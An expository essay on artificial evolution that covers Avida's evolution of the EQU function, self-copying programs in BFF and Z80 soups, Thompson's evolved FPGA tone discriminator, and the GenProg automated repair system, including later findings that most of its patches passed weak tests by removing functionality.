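Tierra's programs only had to copy themselves. Avida, a later system, can also reward programs for solving problems, which gives an experimenter separate functions to test. Each organism in Avida has its own genome, a circular list of instructions, and simulated processor. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used Avida to study how complex abilities evolve. They started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor. Fifteen of its instructions handled efficient copying, and the other 35 were filler that did nothing.

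An organism received processor time in proportion to its length, multiplied by a reward for each logic function it performed on 32-bit inputs. Only one of Avida's 26 instructions, nand, performs logic, so organisms had to build every other logic function from it. The reward for a function was 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of nand operations needed to perform it.

| Functions | Fewest nand operations | Reward |
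|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | × 2 |
| AND, OR_N (A or not B) | 2 | × 4 |
| OR, AND_N (A and not B) | 3 | × 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | × 16 |
| EQU | 5 | × 32 |

EQU returns 1 at every position where its two inputs agree and 0 where they differ. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions and could not copy itself. Because the rewards multiply, an organism that performs all nine functions gets 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) times as much processor time as one of the same length that performs none.

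EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved, even though these populations tried more genotypes on average. No particular simpler function was essential. In a third set of runs, the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, in 36 different combinations, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations.

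### Harmful steps in the lineage

Avida recorded the complete lineage of every organism. In one population that Lenski and colleagues examined in detail, the most common genotype at the end was 344 steps from the ancestor. A step is a birth at which the offspring's genome differed from its parent's. The logic function EQU appeared at step 111. Of the first 111 steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it.

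Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3 percent, but two reduced it by more than half. One of these disrupted copying, and the next mutation in the lineage undid the damage. The other, at step 110, left the organism unable to perform NAND. Only two organisms ever had this genotype, but the next step produced EQU.

The researchers couldn't tell from the lineage whether step 110 had contributed to EQU or had merely come before it, so they reversed that mutation in the first organism that performed EQU. EQU disappeared, which showed that it depended on the harmful mutation. In five of the 23 populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful, and reversing it removed EQU in three of those five. A maintainer who reviewed such a history one change at a time would probably want to undo step 110, because it broke a working function and fixed nothing.

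### Replacing one instruction at a time

Researchers can use a lineage to find when code arose and a knockout to test what it does now. The first organism in the case study to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Lenski and colleagues replaced one of them with a null instruction, which does nothing, ran the altered program and recorded which functions it lost. They restored the original instruction and repeated the test for each of the other 59. The results formed a table with a row for each instruction and a column for each function, including self-copying.

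Replacing an instruction with a null instruction keeps the rest of the program in place, whereas deleting it would shift every later instruction. The null instruction must also have no effect, because one that behaved like Avida's ordinary no-operations could change which register the preceding instruction uses and so introduce a new fault.

EQU stopped working when the researchers disabled any one of 35 instructions. Eight of the 35 came from the ancestor and 27 had evolved. All but one of those 27 were present before any organism in the lineage performed EQU. The last mutation supplied the remaining instruction and completed the function, but EQU also depended on the other 34.

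The table also shows that EQU would be hard to extract as a separate routine. Of the 35 instructions, 22 also served simpler functions, and three were essential for copying. Someone who changed one of these to improve EQU might break something else. Such damage also occurred during evolution. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed at least one simpler function.

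### What single knockouts miss

Across the 23 populations, the number of instructions that EQU appeared to need ranged from 17 to 43, with a median of 28. The lowest count was suspicious because it was two fewer than in the researchers' own program. They examined the organism with that count and found that it was partly redundant, so disabling one instruction at a time did not reveal every instruction that EQU used.

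A three-line program shows how this happens. Suppose all registers start at zero and r0 holds the output:

1. r1 = a NAND b
2. r2 = a NAND b
3. r0 = r1 OR r2

| Lines disabled | Output |
|---|---|
| none | a NAND b |
| 1 | a NAND b |
| 2 | a NAND b |
| 3 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 |

Single knockouts show only line 3 to be necessary, but line 3 alone always gives 0. Likewise, each of the other 25 instructions in the 60-instruction organism is dispensable for EQU when the rest are present, but an engineer may not be able to remove all 25 together. Testing every pair of instructions would take 1,770 further runs, and testing every group of three would take 34,220.

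Knockouts, like trial deletion, can also mislead when two instructions cancel each other out. Disabling either one alone can break the program, so both look necessary even though both could be removed together. Lenski and colleagues call their counts minimum estimates of how many instructions an organism uses for a function. The counts don't estimate the length of the shortest program that could perform the function, or show what each instruction contributes.

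### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both began with a program that someone had written, whereas the main experiments in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Each string was a program in BFF, which extends a deliberately minimal programming language and has ten instructions. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and split it again. There was no fitness function, but a program could overwrite itself or its partner. In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds.

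To find out how self-copying programs arose, the researchers gave each byte a hidden label recording when and where it originated. Whenever a program copied a byte, it copied the label too. In one run, they traced the first self-copying program to one string at round 2,355 and found where its parts had come from. A different family of self-copying programs later took over the population.

They also explained how one of these programs works. With the inactive bytes removed, it begins `[[{.>]-]` and ends with the same characters in reverse. The central loop, `[{.>]`, moves the write position one place left, copies a byte there and moves the read position one place right. It therefore fills the partner's memory from the end backwards with a reversed copy, which is identical to the original because the program is a palindrome.

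A knockout experiment on this program needs to test whether the offspring can reproduce, not only whether the program can make a copy. The program doesn't need to execute its mirrored ending to copy itself, so disabling a character there would appear harmless if only the copying were tested. But the copy would have that fault in its opening loop and might not be able to reproduce.

### How much the history explains

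*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of this kind. The test runs a program beside random bytes, runs the resulting copy beside new random bytes, and continues for five generations. It repeats this with different random bytes and compares the results. It allows for bytes that a program doesn't need to copy. It isn't perfect, since one program that shifts itself by two positions on each run scores highly until its copying code is destroyed.

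This test led the researchers, who included some of the original team, to revise an important conclusion of *Computational Life*. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had attributed the self-copying programs mainly to interaction and self-modification, partly because the programs took over just as often without random mutations. But the 2024 experiments detected these programs only after they had spread. When Knierim and colleagues looked for the first one, they found it after about 5 million programs in BFF, compared with 29 million when they generated strings uniformly at random. Giving each byte an even chance of being an instruction reduced the number to 450,000, and adding one byte value that helped align the reading and writing positions reduced it to 94,000.

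The comparison somewhat favours random generation, because the researchers already knew what a self-copying program needed, although choosing at random between instructions and inactive bytes is a simple method. Programs must interact for copies to spread, but interaction doesn't seem to be an especially good way to find the first self-copying program. Researchers can use the byte labels to trace accurately how a program arose in one run, but not to show that it had to arise that way.

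Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, disabled instructions for an entire population. Their 32-byte programs ran on a simulated Z80, a real 8-bit processor, and interacted more often if they could calculate a given polynomial. The researchers inspected the programs, followed their execution and identified two main ways of copying. Early programs used a long series of load and push instructions that filled all 32 bytes. Later ones used LDIR, a single instruction that copies a block of memory, and so had room left for calculation.

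The researchers then made LDIR and two related instructions do nothing in every program. Another method evolved, in which a loop copied one byte at a time with an instruction called LDD. This method took over much more slowly, and without the polynomial tasks it had still not fully taken over after ten million rounds. The experiment showed that the population could find a replacement for LDIR, whereas disabling LDIR in a finished program would show that the program depends on it.

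Cicala and colleagues also recorded which group of programs had most recently supplied material to each lineage. They warn that this doesn't identify where the code that solves a task came from, because that code may be older than the transfer or have arisen from a later mutation. Labels on individual bytes give a more precise history, but they don't show what the bytes do.

Some programs used the same code differently in different settings. During a polynomial test, register D held the input, which was usually nonzero, but during interactions D started at zero. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to stop early when D was nonzero and continue when it was zero. This saved time in the tests without preventing the programs from copying themselves. Disabling that check and testing the program in only one setting could fail to reveal the check's effect in the other.

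The smallest LDIR copier that the researchers tested for robustness depends even more heavily on its surroundings. Its four working bytes set one register to 32 and execute LDIR, and they rely on the simulator to set the other registers to zero beforehand. A zero in LDIR's length register means 65,536 bytes, but two programs share only 64 bytes of memory, so the copying wraps around that memory harmlessly until the simulator stops it. On a Z80 with 64 kilobytes of writable memory and the same starting registers, those four bytes would fill all of it with copies of the first 32 bytes.

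## A chip configuration evolved to tell two tones apart

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved circuits on a real chip, and his best circuit relied on electrical effects in the silicon that its wiring diagram did not show. This dependence was stranger than the Z80 copier's. He first reported the experiment in 1996 and described it fully in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997).

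Thompson evolved a string of 1,800 bits that configures a chip. The bits set switches that determine what the chip's components do and how they connect; they aren't instructions that a processor runs in order. The experiment still bears on software because the string, like source code, was complete. Anyone could copy it into another chip of the same model, and an engineer could read it by looking up each bit in the chip's documentation. But the settings didn't explain how the circuit told the tones apart, and the circuit worked less well on another chip.

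### The circuit and its task

The chip, a Xilinx XC6216, was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose connections users can change by loading new bits. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of its 64 by 64 cells. Each cell can compute a simple logical function of signals from its neighbours to the north, east, south and west. On each side, it sends out either the result of that function or a signal that arrived from one of the other three sides. Two bits per side, or eight in all, select among these four options, and the cell's other ten bits select the function and its inputs. No setting can damage the chip, so Thompson could load random strings of bits and see what they did.

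The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer could do this easily with a clock (a regular signal to time the waves against) or with a resistor and a capacitor outside the chip, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the waves repeat every 1,000,000 and 100,000 nanoseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible.

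### How Thompson scored the circuits

The search began with 50 random strings. In each generation, the computer kept the best string unchanged and filled the other 49 places by breeding. It picked parents by rank, so that the best string had on average twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. The probability of crossover was 0.7, and each crossover joined the first part of one parent to the last part of another. Mutation flipped an average of 2.7 of the 1,800 bits in a string.

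The computer tested every string on the real chip. It played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while an integrator added up the output voltage during each burst. Fitness was proportional to

|k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts)|

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that differ by less than one percent. A perfect circuit averages 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other, which gives the largest possible difference. A plain wire from input to output averages about 2.5 volts for both, because a square wave is high half of the time at any frequency, so it should score zero. But Thompson's equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. With both constants set to 1, the wire earned a small positive score and the search could not get past it. He chose the constants to cancel this bias.

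This score also rewarded small improvements. A circuit that averaged 2.6 volts for one tone and 2.5 for the other would score higher than the wire. In earlier attempts, which failed, Thompson had scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. Such a score can sometimes work, though. *Evolution in Materio* describes a later experiment with a different physical medium, where the fitness function was the percentage of samples on the correct side of a voltage threshold. Some attempts failed, but the experimenters evolved a device that separated 100 Hz from 5 kHz.

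The best circuit in Thompson's first generation produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 220 the best one roughly copied its input to its output, and by generation 1,400 its output was mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz. By generation 2,800 the outputs had swapped, which didn't affect the score because the formula ignores the sign. Accounts of the experiment differ on how many generations it took, perhaps because there are several reasonable places to stop counting. The output looked perfect in a photograph from generation 3,500, the last stray spikes disappeared at about 4,100, and Thompson analysed the best circuit of generation 5,000. Reaching generation 5,000 required about 250,000 tests of five seconds each, or just over two weeks of continuous testing.

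Some of the intermediate outputs would have looked absurd to a digital designer. The transistors in a logic gate amplify their input so strongly that the output normally ends up fully high or fully low. Digital designers give each gate time to settle before its inputs change, so they can treat every signal as a zero or a one. Thompson's fitness function did not require the cells to settle. They fed signals back to one another continuously, and their outputs could take voltages between high and low.

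### Necessary cells with no path to the output

To find the working part of the final circuit, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output and discarded the rest, much as the backward pass discards structural introns from a list of instructions. To be safe, he treated every input to a cell's function as if it might matter, even when it logically could not. About half of the cells and wires remained.

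He then went back to the full circuit and clamped cells, which means fixing the result of a cell's function at 0 or 1. As in trial deletion, a program clamped a random cell to a random value and kept the clamp only if fitness did not fall. Because the clamps accumulate, this method avoids the problem single knockouts have with redundant parts.

Clamping any one of certain cells in the top-left corner did too little harm to measure, even though Thompson used longer tests than during evolution. Once the program had clamped all of these cells, the damage was obvious. He dealt with them by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes after each change to catch occasional spikes. Automatic simplification of software could go wrong in the same way if each deletion causes a loss too small for a noisy test to detect.

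Thompson was left with 32 cells that he could not clamp without making the circuit worse. Some of them had no path to the output, so his first method had already discarded them. Clamping one of these in the top-left corner caused unwanted pulses or a slight delay. Clamping another did severe damage, although none of its neighbours used the result of its function. Two working connections passed through that cell. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

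Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) calls these parts apparently unnecessary. They would be introns if the wiring diagram showed every way one cell can affect another. An engineer who used the diagram to tidy the circuit would have broken it, and only a test on the chip would have revealed the mistake.

### Changes of temperature and position

Thompson also tested the final circuit outside the conditions in which it evolved. He heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening.

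| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| 31.2 °C, original position | Correct for both tones; steadily low below 1.6 kHz and steadily high above 4.5 kHz |
| 43.0 °C | Output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes drops to 0 volts |
| 23.5 °C | Output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumps to 5 volts |
| Another region of the same chip | Score of the best circuit falls by about 7 percent |

Heat moved the circuit's switching range towards higher frequencies, and cold moved it towards lower ones. The circuit had no time reference except its own components, whose resistance, capacitance and delays all vary with temperature. The test tones lay well outside the range from 1.6 to 4.5 kHz, so the circuit could tolerate some shift before it made mistakes.

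The final circuit worked perfectly across a range of about 10 °C, the same range over which the chip's temperature had varied during evolution. That range would be poor for a commercial product. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes the circuit as working only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. This is only loosely true, since the circuit did not need one exact temperature.

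Thompson moved the entire final population to another part of the chip. The string that had been best in the old position lost about 7 percent of its fitness, but another string came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, the population contained a perfect circuit again. He then moved this population back to the original region. Its best string again lost fitness, but another string worked perfectly.

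An engineer who had saved only the best string would therefore have had a worse circuit in the new position and nothing to repair it with. The rest of the population supplied alternatives, and the fitness function made it possible to adapt them, so both would be worth keeping with the finished design. The design also performed worse on a different chip of the same model, as Thompson had expected, because no two chips have exactly the same delays.

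### How the circuit measures a pulse

By 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell had explained most of how this circuit worked, though people often cite it as one that nobody ever understood. They began by treating every cell as if it were an ordinary logic gate and drawing the corresponding logic diagram, which they divided into parts A, B and C. The diagram contained feedback loops, so they didn't expect it to describe the circuit completely. But it showed that in many of the gates one input could make the others irrelevant, as a 0 did for the ANDs in Langdon's trees. Whenever the tone went high, a series of these gates broke all the loops in parts A and B, and both parts settled within 20 nanoseconds.

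The two researchers then replaced the continuous tones with single pulses and discovered that the circuit measures how long its input stays high. That is 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone and 500 for the 1 kHz tone. The length of time the input stays low makes no difference. One cycle goes like this:

1. The input goes high. Parts A and B stop changing, and part C, a loop that feeds its own value back to itself, keeps the output where it was.
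2. The circuit stays still until the input goes low.
3. Part A begins to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation differ according to how long the input was high.
4. Parts B and C turn this difference into a steady output within 200 nanoseconds, and C holds it until the end of the next pulse.

The second step is odd because a stopped circuit should have no way of measuring time. Thompson and Layzell suspected that they had missed some activity, but they looked for it in several ways and found none. They measured the chip's power consumption, which fell to its resting level during a pulse. They also connected internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but they observed every loop at least once while it still worked. Finally, they built a detector from two spare cells to catch pulses too short to show up at the pin.

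They also tried to reproduce the circuit, first in a digital simulation with many different delays and stray capacitances, and then with individual multiplexer chips, which contain the kind of switch that the FPGA uses for its gates. Neither version separated the tones. Whatever records the length of the pulse must depend on details of how the FPGA implements the circuit that the logic diagram does not show.

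Thompson and Layzell also examined the first circuit in the evolutionary run that responded to frequency at all. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length, while its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them made changes such as altering the source of an input that a cell's function ignored. In software, such a change would normally affect only an intron, but here these changes accompanied the origin of the behaviour. Part A of the final circuit had similar oscillations.

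This analysis also showed that the cells with no path to the output were fine-tuning the timing. All of them lay on or next to the connections from part A to the other two parts, and the delays along those connections were crucial. When the researchers varied these delays in a simulation, they got much the same faults as when they interfered with the cells.

Thompson and Layzell could not explain how the length of a pulse sets the starting state of part A. They ruled out hidden circuit activity, heating of the chip by its own current, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. Their best guess was that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

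### What a partial explanation is good for

Thompson and Layzell argued that engineers can benefit from analysing an evolved circuit even if they never fully understand it. They warned that such a circuit may not divide into parts with separate functions, a worry Hillis also raised about evolved systems. In that case, an analyst can still ask narrower questions, such as whether the circuit will keep working.

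Evolution alone gives little assurance that the circuit will keep working, because each test lasted only five seconds. A circuit with feedback can work correctly for a long time and then change its behaviour with no outside cause. The analysis indicates that this is very unlikely here, and gives more assurance than any practical amount of testing could. Every time the input goes high, the loops in parts A and B return to the same fixed state, so an unusual pattern in them cannot build up over hours of use.

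The argument applies only while the input keeps going high, so it is less informative about a line that falls silent. Something in the chip also survives the reset and carries information about the pulse's length. Its memory seems short, since a single long or short pulse is enough to switch the output, but nobody has identified what it is. An engineer therefore cannot calculate how it will change as the chip ages, or how large its effect will be in another chip, and would have to test for both.

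### Evolving for varied conditions

As a remedy, Thompson proposed varying the conditions during evolution. He planned to test each string on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and run at different supply voltages, and to score it on its performance across all the chips. The chips could run in parallel, so the tests would take no longer than testing on one. He hoped this would produce a design that worked on any chip of that type, but he was not certain it would. He called his apparatus for controlling the conditions the Evolvatron, according to *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021).

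Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, including Thompson, took up part of this problem in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020). They evolved circuits on a chip of 256 configurable transistors to steer a small wheeled robot. In some experiments they evolved controllers that could work in several areas of the chip. This deals with differences between areas, but an engineer would also need to know about differences between chips.

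Garvie and colleagues also wanted their controllers to work outside simulation. The transistors were real throughout, but during evolution they controlled a simulated robot. The researchers added noise to its sensors and motors at levels they had measured on the real robot. On the real robot, controllers for three tasks scored on average between 93 and 96 percent of their simulated fitness. The team then simplified the evolved circuits and got a useful first explanation of how they worked, but some simplified controllers behaved differently from the originals. The researchers took this as indirect evidence that the originals used subtle electrical dynamics missing from the simplified versions.

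Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tried the opposite approach. In *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (2004), they proposed letting electronics adapt in place during space missions. In an example from Tech Briefs, an AND gate evolved at 27 °C increasingly produced a false response as the temperature rose to 180 °C, so the experimenters evolved another gate for 180 °C. A set of such circuits could together cover a wide range of temperatures. To adapt in place, the device would need to carry a fitness function and a way to run it. Someone moving a software routine into another program has the same choice between testing it for many hosts in advance and adapting it to each one.

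### Repeating the experiment on modern chips

Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon after Thompson's experiment. For almost two decades, other manufacturers' chips were little use for this kind of work because, as Whitley and colleagues explain, manufacturers stopped publishing what each configuration bit does and began to encrypt the bits. The Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA, became usable after Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser worked out its configuration format and made it public in 2015.

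*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated Thompson's experiment on an iCE40 and produced a working tone discriminator. Its method can reconfigure the chip more than 130 times as often as earlier methods. This should help most when the tests are short. Thompson's tests lasted five seconds each, so loading the strings took up very little of his computing time.

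Whitley and colleagues had already used the iCE40 to test whether evolved circuits still depend on a particular chip. They first loaded a hand-designed oscillator into four chips of the same model, and it ran on all four at frequencies between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6 percent. Then they evolved an oscillator on one chip, using 96 cells and no clock, and copied it to the other three. Two produced no measurable output, and the third oscillated at about 30 kHz, far from the intended frequency.

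The evolved oscillator's frequency wandered by up to 100 Hz even on its own chip, so it was a harder test than Thompson's discriminator would have been. It was also sensitive to temperature. At 62 °C its frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. Normal behaviour returned once the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit produced no output for several minutes and began to oscillate only as the chip warmed up.

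## Evolved repairs to existing software

An evolved change is easier to understand when people wrote nearly all of the code around it. GenProg, a system that researchers at the universities of Virginia and New Mexico first presented in 2009, takes a C program with a bug and evolves a few edits that fix the bug. The program's maintainers know the rest of the code, so they have much less to work out than Thompson did with a configuration that had evolved from random bits.

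### How GenProg searches for a repair

GenProg needs the program's source code, a failing test that triggers the bug, and several passing tests that represent what the program must continue to do. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues used one failing test and usually two to six passing tests per program in *GenProg* (2012), their main account of the system.

The first step is to decide where to edit. GenProg records which statements run during each test. A statement that runs only in the failing test gets a weight of 1, and one that also runs in a passing test gets 0.01 or zero. GenProg never changes a statement that the failing test doesn't reach. *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair* (Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) reports that this left 34 of 6,470 statements as likely places to edit in a game called atris.

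Mutation then deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps two statements. GenProg copies these statements from elsewhere in the same program instead of writing new code, on the assumption that a program with a mistake in one place probably handles a similar situation correctly somewhere else. It also treats each statement as a unit, so it can delete or copy a whole "if" statement but can't change a plus to a minus inside a formula. Crossover exchanges edits between variants. Forrest and colleagues compared two versions of crossover and found that neither was clearly better.

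To score a variant, GenProg compiles it and runs the tests. The variant earns 1 point for each test it passes that the original program also passed, and 10 points for each test it passes that the original failed. Variants that don't compile score zero. The better variants become parents, and the search stops when a variant passes every test or the generation limit is reached. Populations are small, at 40 variants, and runs last only 10 or 20 generations.

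A good example is the bug that froze Microsoft's Zune music players on 31 December 2008. The faulty code converted a count of days since the start of 1980 into a year. While more than 365 days remained, a loop subtracted a year's days and moved on to the next. In a leap year, it did this only if more than 366 days remained. On the last day of a leap year, exactly 366 remained, so the loop subtracted nothing and ran forever.

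Forrest and colleagues tested GenProg's repairs on five dates that the original program handled correctly and two that froze it. Each of the five was worth 1 point and each of the two was worth 10, so the original scored 5 out of 25. In the first generation, one variant gained two extra pieces of code that subtracted 366 days. It handled one of the two dates that had frozen the program but failed on four of the other five, which gave it a score of 11. The variant survived unchanged until generation 6, when further edits made it pass all seven tests.

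GenProg made 100 attempts to repair each of 16 C programs. On average, 77 percent of attempts produced a variant that passed every test. A successful attempt took about six minutes.

### Cutting a repair down with delta debugging

The winning variant typically contains at least ten times as many changes as the repair needs. GenProg removes the surplus by delta debugging, a method Andreas Zeller devised for finding which of many changes to a program broke it. GenProg treats the variant as a list of edits to the original program, applies only some of them, and discards the others if all the tests still pass. It begins with large groups of edits and moves to smaller ones.

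Suppose a function that averages a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty, because it divides by zero. Evolution has produced a variant with four edits that passes all the tests:

1. It sets the total to zero twice instead of once.
2. It swaps two lines that print messages.
3. It inserts a check, copied from another function, that returns 0 if the list is empty.
4. It adds a line after the final return, where it can never run.

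| Edits applied | Test result | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Crashes on the empty list | Try the other half |
| 3 and 4 | All pass | Discard 1 and 2 |
| 3 | All pass | Discard 4 |

Delta debugging isolates edit 3 in three test runs, whereas trying every combination of the four edits would take up to 16. Each additional edit doubles the number of combinations, but the number of runs delta debugging needs grows at worst with the square of the number of edits. In GenProg's experiments, the number of runs was usually proportional to the number of edits.

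No single edit can be removed from the resulting set, but it isn't always the smallest set that works. If edits 1 and 2 together had also prevented the crash, the first run would have passed and the procedure would have discarded edit 3. It would then have kept both 1 and 2, since neither is enough alone.

In the Zune repair, delta debugging reduced three changes to two, which together move the subtraction of 366 days so that it happens in every leap year. The discarded change was not an intron, because it left the count of days at −366 instead of 0 on the last day of a leap year. The function prints only the year, so no test could detect the difference. Like the trial deletion used on Push programs, delta debugging preserves only the behaviour that the tests measure.

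### Reviewing a short patch

Programmers normally review a change as a patch, a list of the lines it removes and adds. GenProg's final patches for the 16 programs averaged 5.1 lines. One of them repaired wu-ftpd, a file server that passed users' commands to a printing function in a way that let attackers take control of the machine. The patch changes only that call, replacing the user's command with an empty string. A reviewer can see that the attack no longer works there and that the server no longer repeats the command in its detailed output.

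Engineers can start reading a patch by asking which inputs the program will now treat differently. That is a narrower task than understanding Langdon's tree with 111 working nodes, where they have to work out the purpose of every part.

Engineers who read a short patch can also notice lost functionality that the tests missed. GenProg repaired a security hole in PHP, a language for websites, by changing a condition so that requests to replace a single character in a string did nothing. Le Goues and colleagues recognised from the code that the patch had disabled an ordinary feature, but the 100,000 randomly generated requests they sent to the patched system exposed no new failures.

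In *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability* (2012), Fry, Landau and Weimer tested whether people could work with such patches. Weimer was also one of GenProg's developers. The researchers recruited 157 participants: 27 final-year undergraduates, 14 graduate students and 116 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. After they excluded participants with low scores, 102 people and more than 2,100 answers remained.

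Each participant saw 23 fifty-line fragments of C code and answered a question about one line in each. The questions resembled those that programmers ask during maintenance, such as what value a variable has at that line or what conditions must hold for the program to reach it. The fragments came from 32 real bugs. Some showed the original faulty code, and others included a human patch that developers kept, a human patch that they later withdrew, or a GenProg patch. The GenProg patches appeared both with and without comments that another program generated to describe what each change did. Human patches came with their commit messages, if they had any.

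People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of patch. Compared with the original code, people took 20.9 percent longer to reach a correct answer with the lasting human patches and 10.6 percent less time with the commented GenProg patches. This difference was only just significant (p slightly below 0.048). GenProg patches without comments saved no time on average. Nobody tested human patches with the generated comments, so the comments may explain more of the time saved than the evolved code does.

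The questions tested whether people could follow the code, not whether the patch was right. In one of the study's examples, PHP had a bug in a function that compares parts of strings. PHP's developers fixed it by deleting three lines from that function, but GenProg instead changed a function that strips spaces and other unwanted characters from the ends of strings. The original version of that second function shortened a string by one for each unwanted character at its end, while the patched version always shortens it by exactly one. PHP doesn't count the terminating null character in a string's length, so the patched function should turn "hello" into "hell".

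Fry and colleagues considered the GenProg patch and the human patch functionally equivalent, because both passed the test for the bug and 8,471 other tests. Compared with the original code, participants were about 6 percent more accurate with the commented GenProg patch and slightly less accurate with the human patch. They could understand the evolved patch well, although it appears to break one of PHP's most basic functions.

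### How many of the patches were correct

A test suite that large ought to detect a broken trimming function. It probably didn't because of a fault in how GenProg ran PHP's tests, which Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found when they reanalysed GenProg's results in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. The script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of PHP, so a patch could break the script used to test it. If the script crashed, GenProg could record a pass. The tests for libtiff, an image library, had a simpler fault, since 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program ended without reporting an error and did not check the image it produced.

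Qi and colleagues reanalyzed GenProg's largest experiment, in which its developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects. Only 110 of the 414 patches behind that claim gave the right output on all the tests. Qi and colleagues judged 5 of those 110 correct, and these 5 repaired two defects. They had a test that exposed the fault in every incorrect patch, so their verdicts did not rest on opinion or on differences in style from the human repair.

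They also found that 104 of the 110 patches amounted to a single deletion, or to an added line that exited a function or the whole program early. So they built Kali, a repair system that can only remove functionality, by deleting code, making a function return early, or forcing a condition to always be true or false. They compared it with GenProg and two related systems: RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which tries to skip edits equivalent to ones already tested.

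| System | Defects tried | Repairs reported | Defects with a patch that passes the tests | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | | 27 | 3 |

Kali, which only removes code, did at least as well as the other systems. It also fixed both of the defects that GenProg had fixed correctly, so removing code was the right repair for those two. Of the 105 defects, 36 were deliberate changes in what a program did rather than real bugs, but this doesn't explain why so many accepted patches were wrong.

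Patches that deleted code passed so often because a typical test suite contained one test that triggered a fault in some feature and no test that needed the feature to work. Removing the feature was the easiest way to pass. One patch left gzip, a compression program, unable to decompress ordinary files. Another removed a faulty safety check from libtiff, which brought back a known security hole. These patches were easy to read, and a maintainer who knew what the deleted lines were for would probably have rejected them.

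Le Goues and colleagues had already seen this happen with nullhttpd, a small web server that attackers could crash with a malicious version of the POST request browsers use to submit forms. GenProg disabled POST requests altogether when no test sent a valid one. Adding that test led it to a five-line repair that rerouted the requests through safer code elsewhere in the server.

Programmers call this overfitting to a test suite: the program passes the tests used in the search but fails the wider requirements those tests were meant to check. On a separate benchmark of 998 bugs, the quality of patches from GenProg and a similar tool depended on how much of the program the tests covered. For programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were as likely to break behaviour covered by independent tests as to repair it.

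Better tests can reject bad patches without helping GenProg find correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those faults, it found no patches. One reason is that a correct repair often needs code that GenProg cannot assemble from the program's existing statements. A system with a richer set of edits could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could express only three of those.

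The scoring also gave evolution little guidance. Most defects had only one failing test, so a variant could score higher than the original program only by passing every test. Thompson's circuits, by contrast, could improve by a tenth of a volt at a time. This lack of guidance would explain why RSRepair's random search reportedly found patches faster than GenProg.

### The reply from GenProg's developers

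The closest thing to a reply is *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a retrospective by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), which discusses patch quality without naming Qi. It argues that GenProg mattered mainly for showing that a computer could generate useful patches for real programs at all. It accepts that tests describe only part of what a program should do, but considers the usual standard, comparison with the developers' own repair, too strict, because a bug can be repaired in many ways and experienced programmers also choose different ones.

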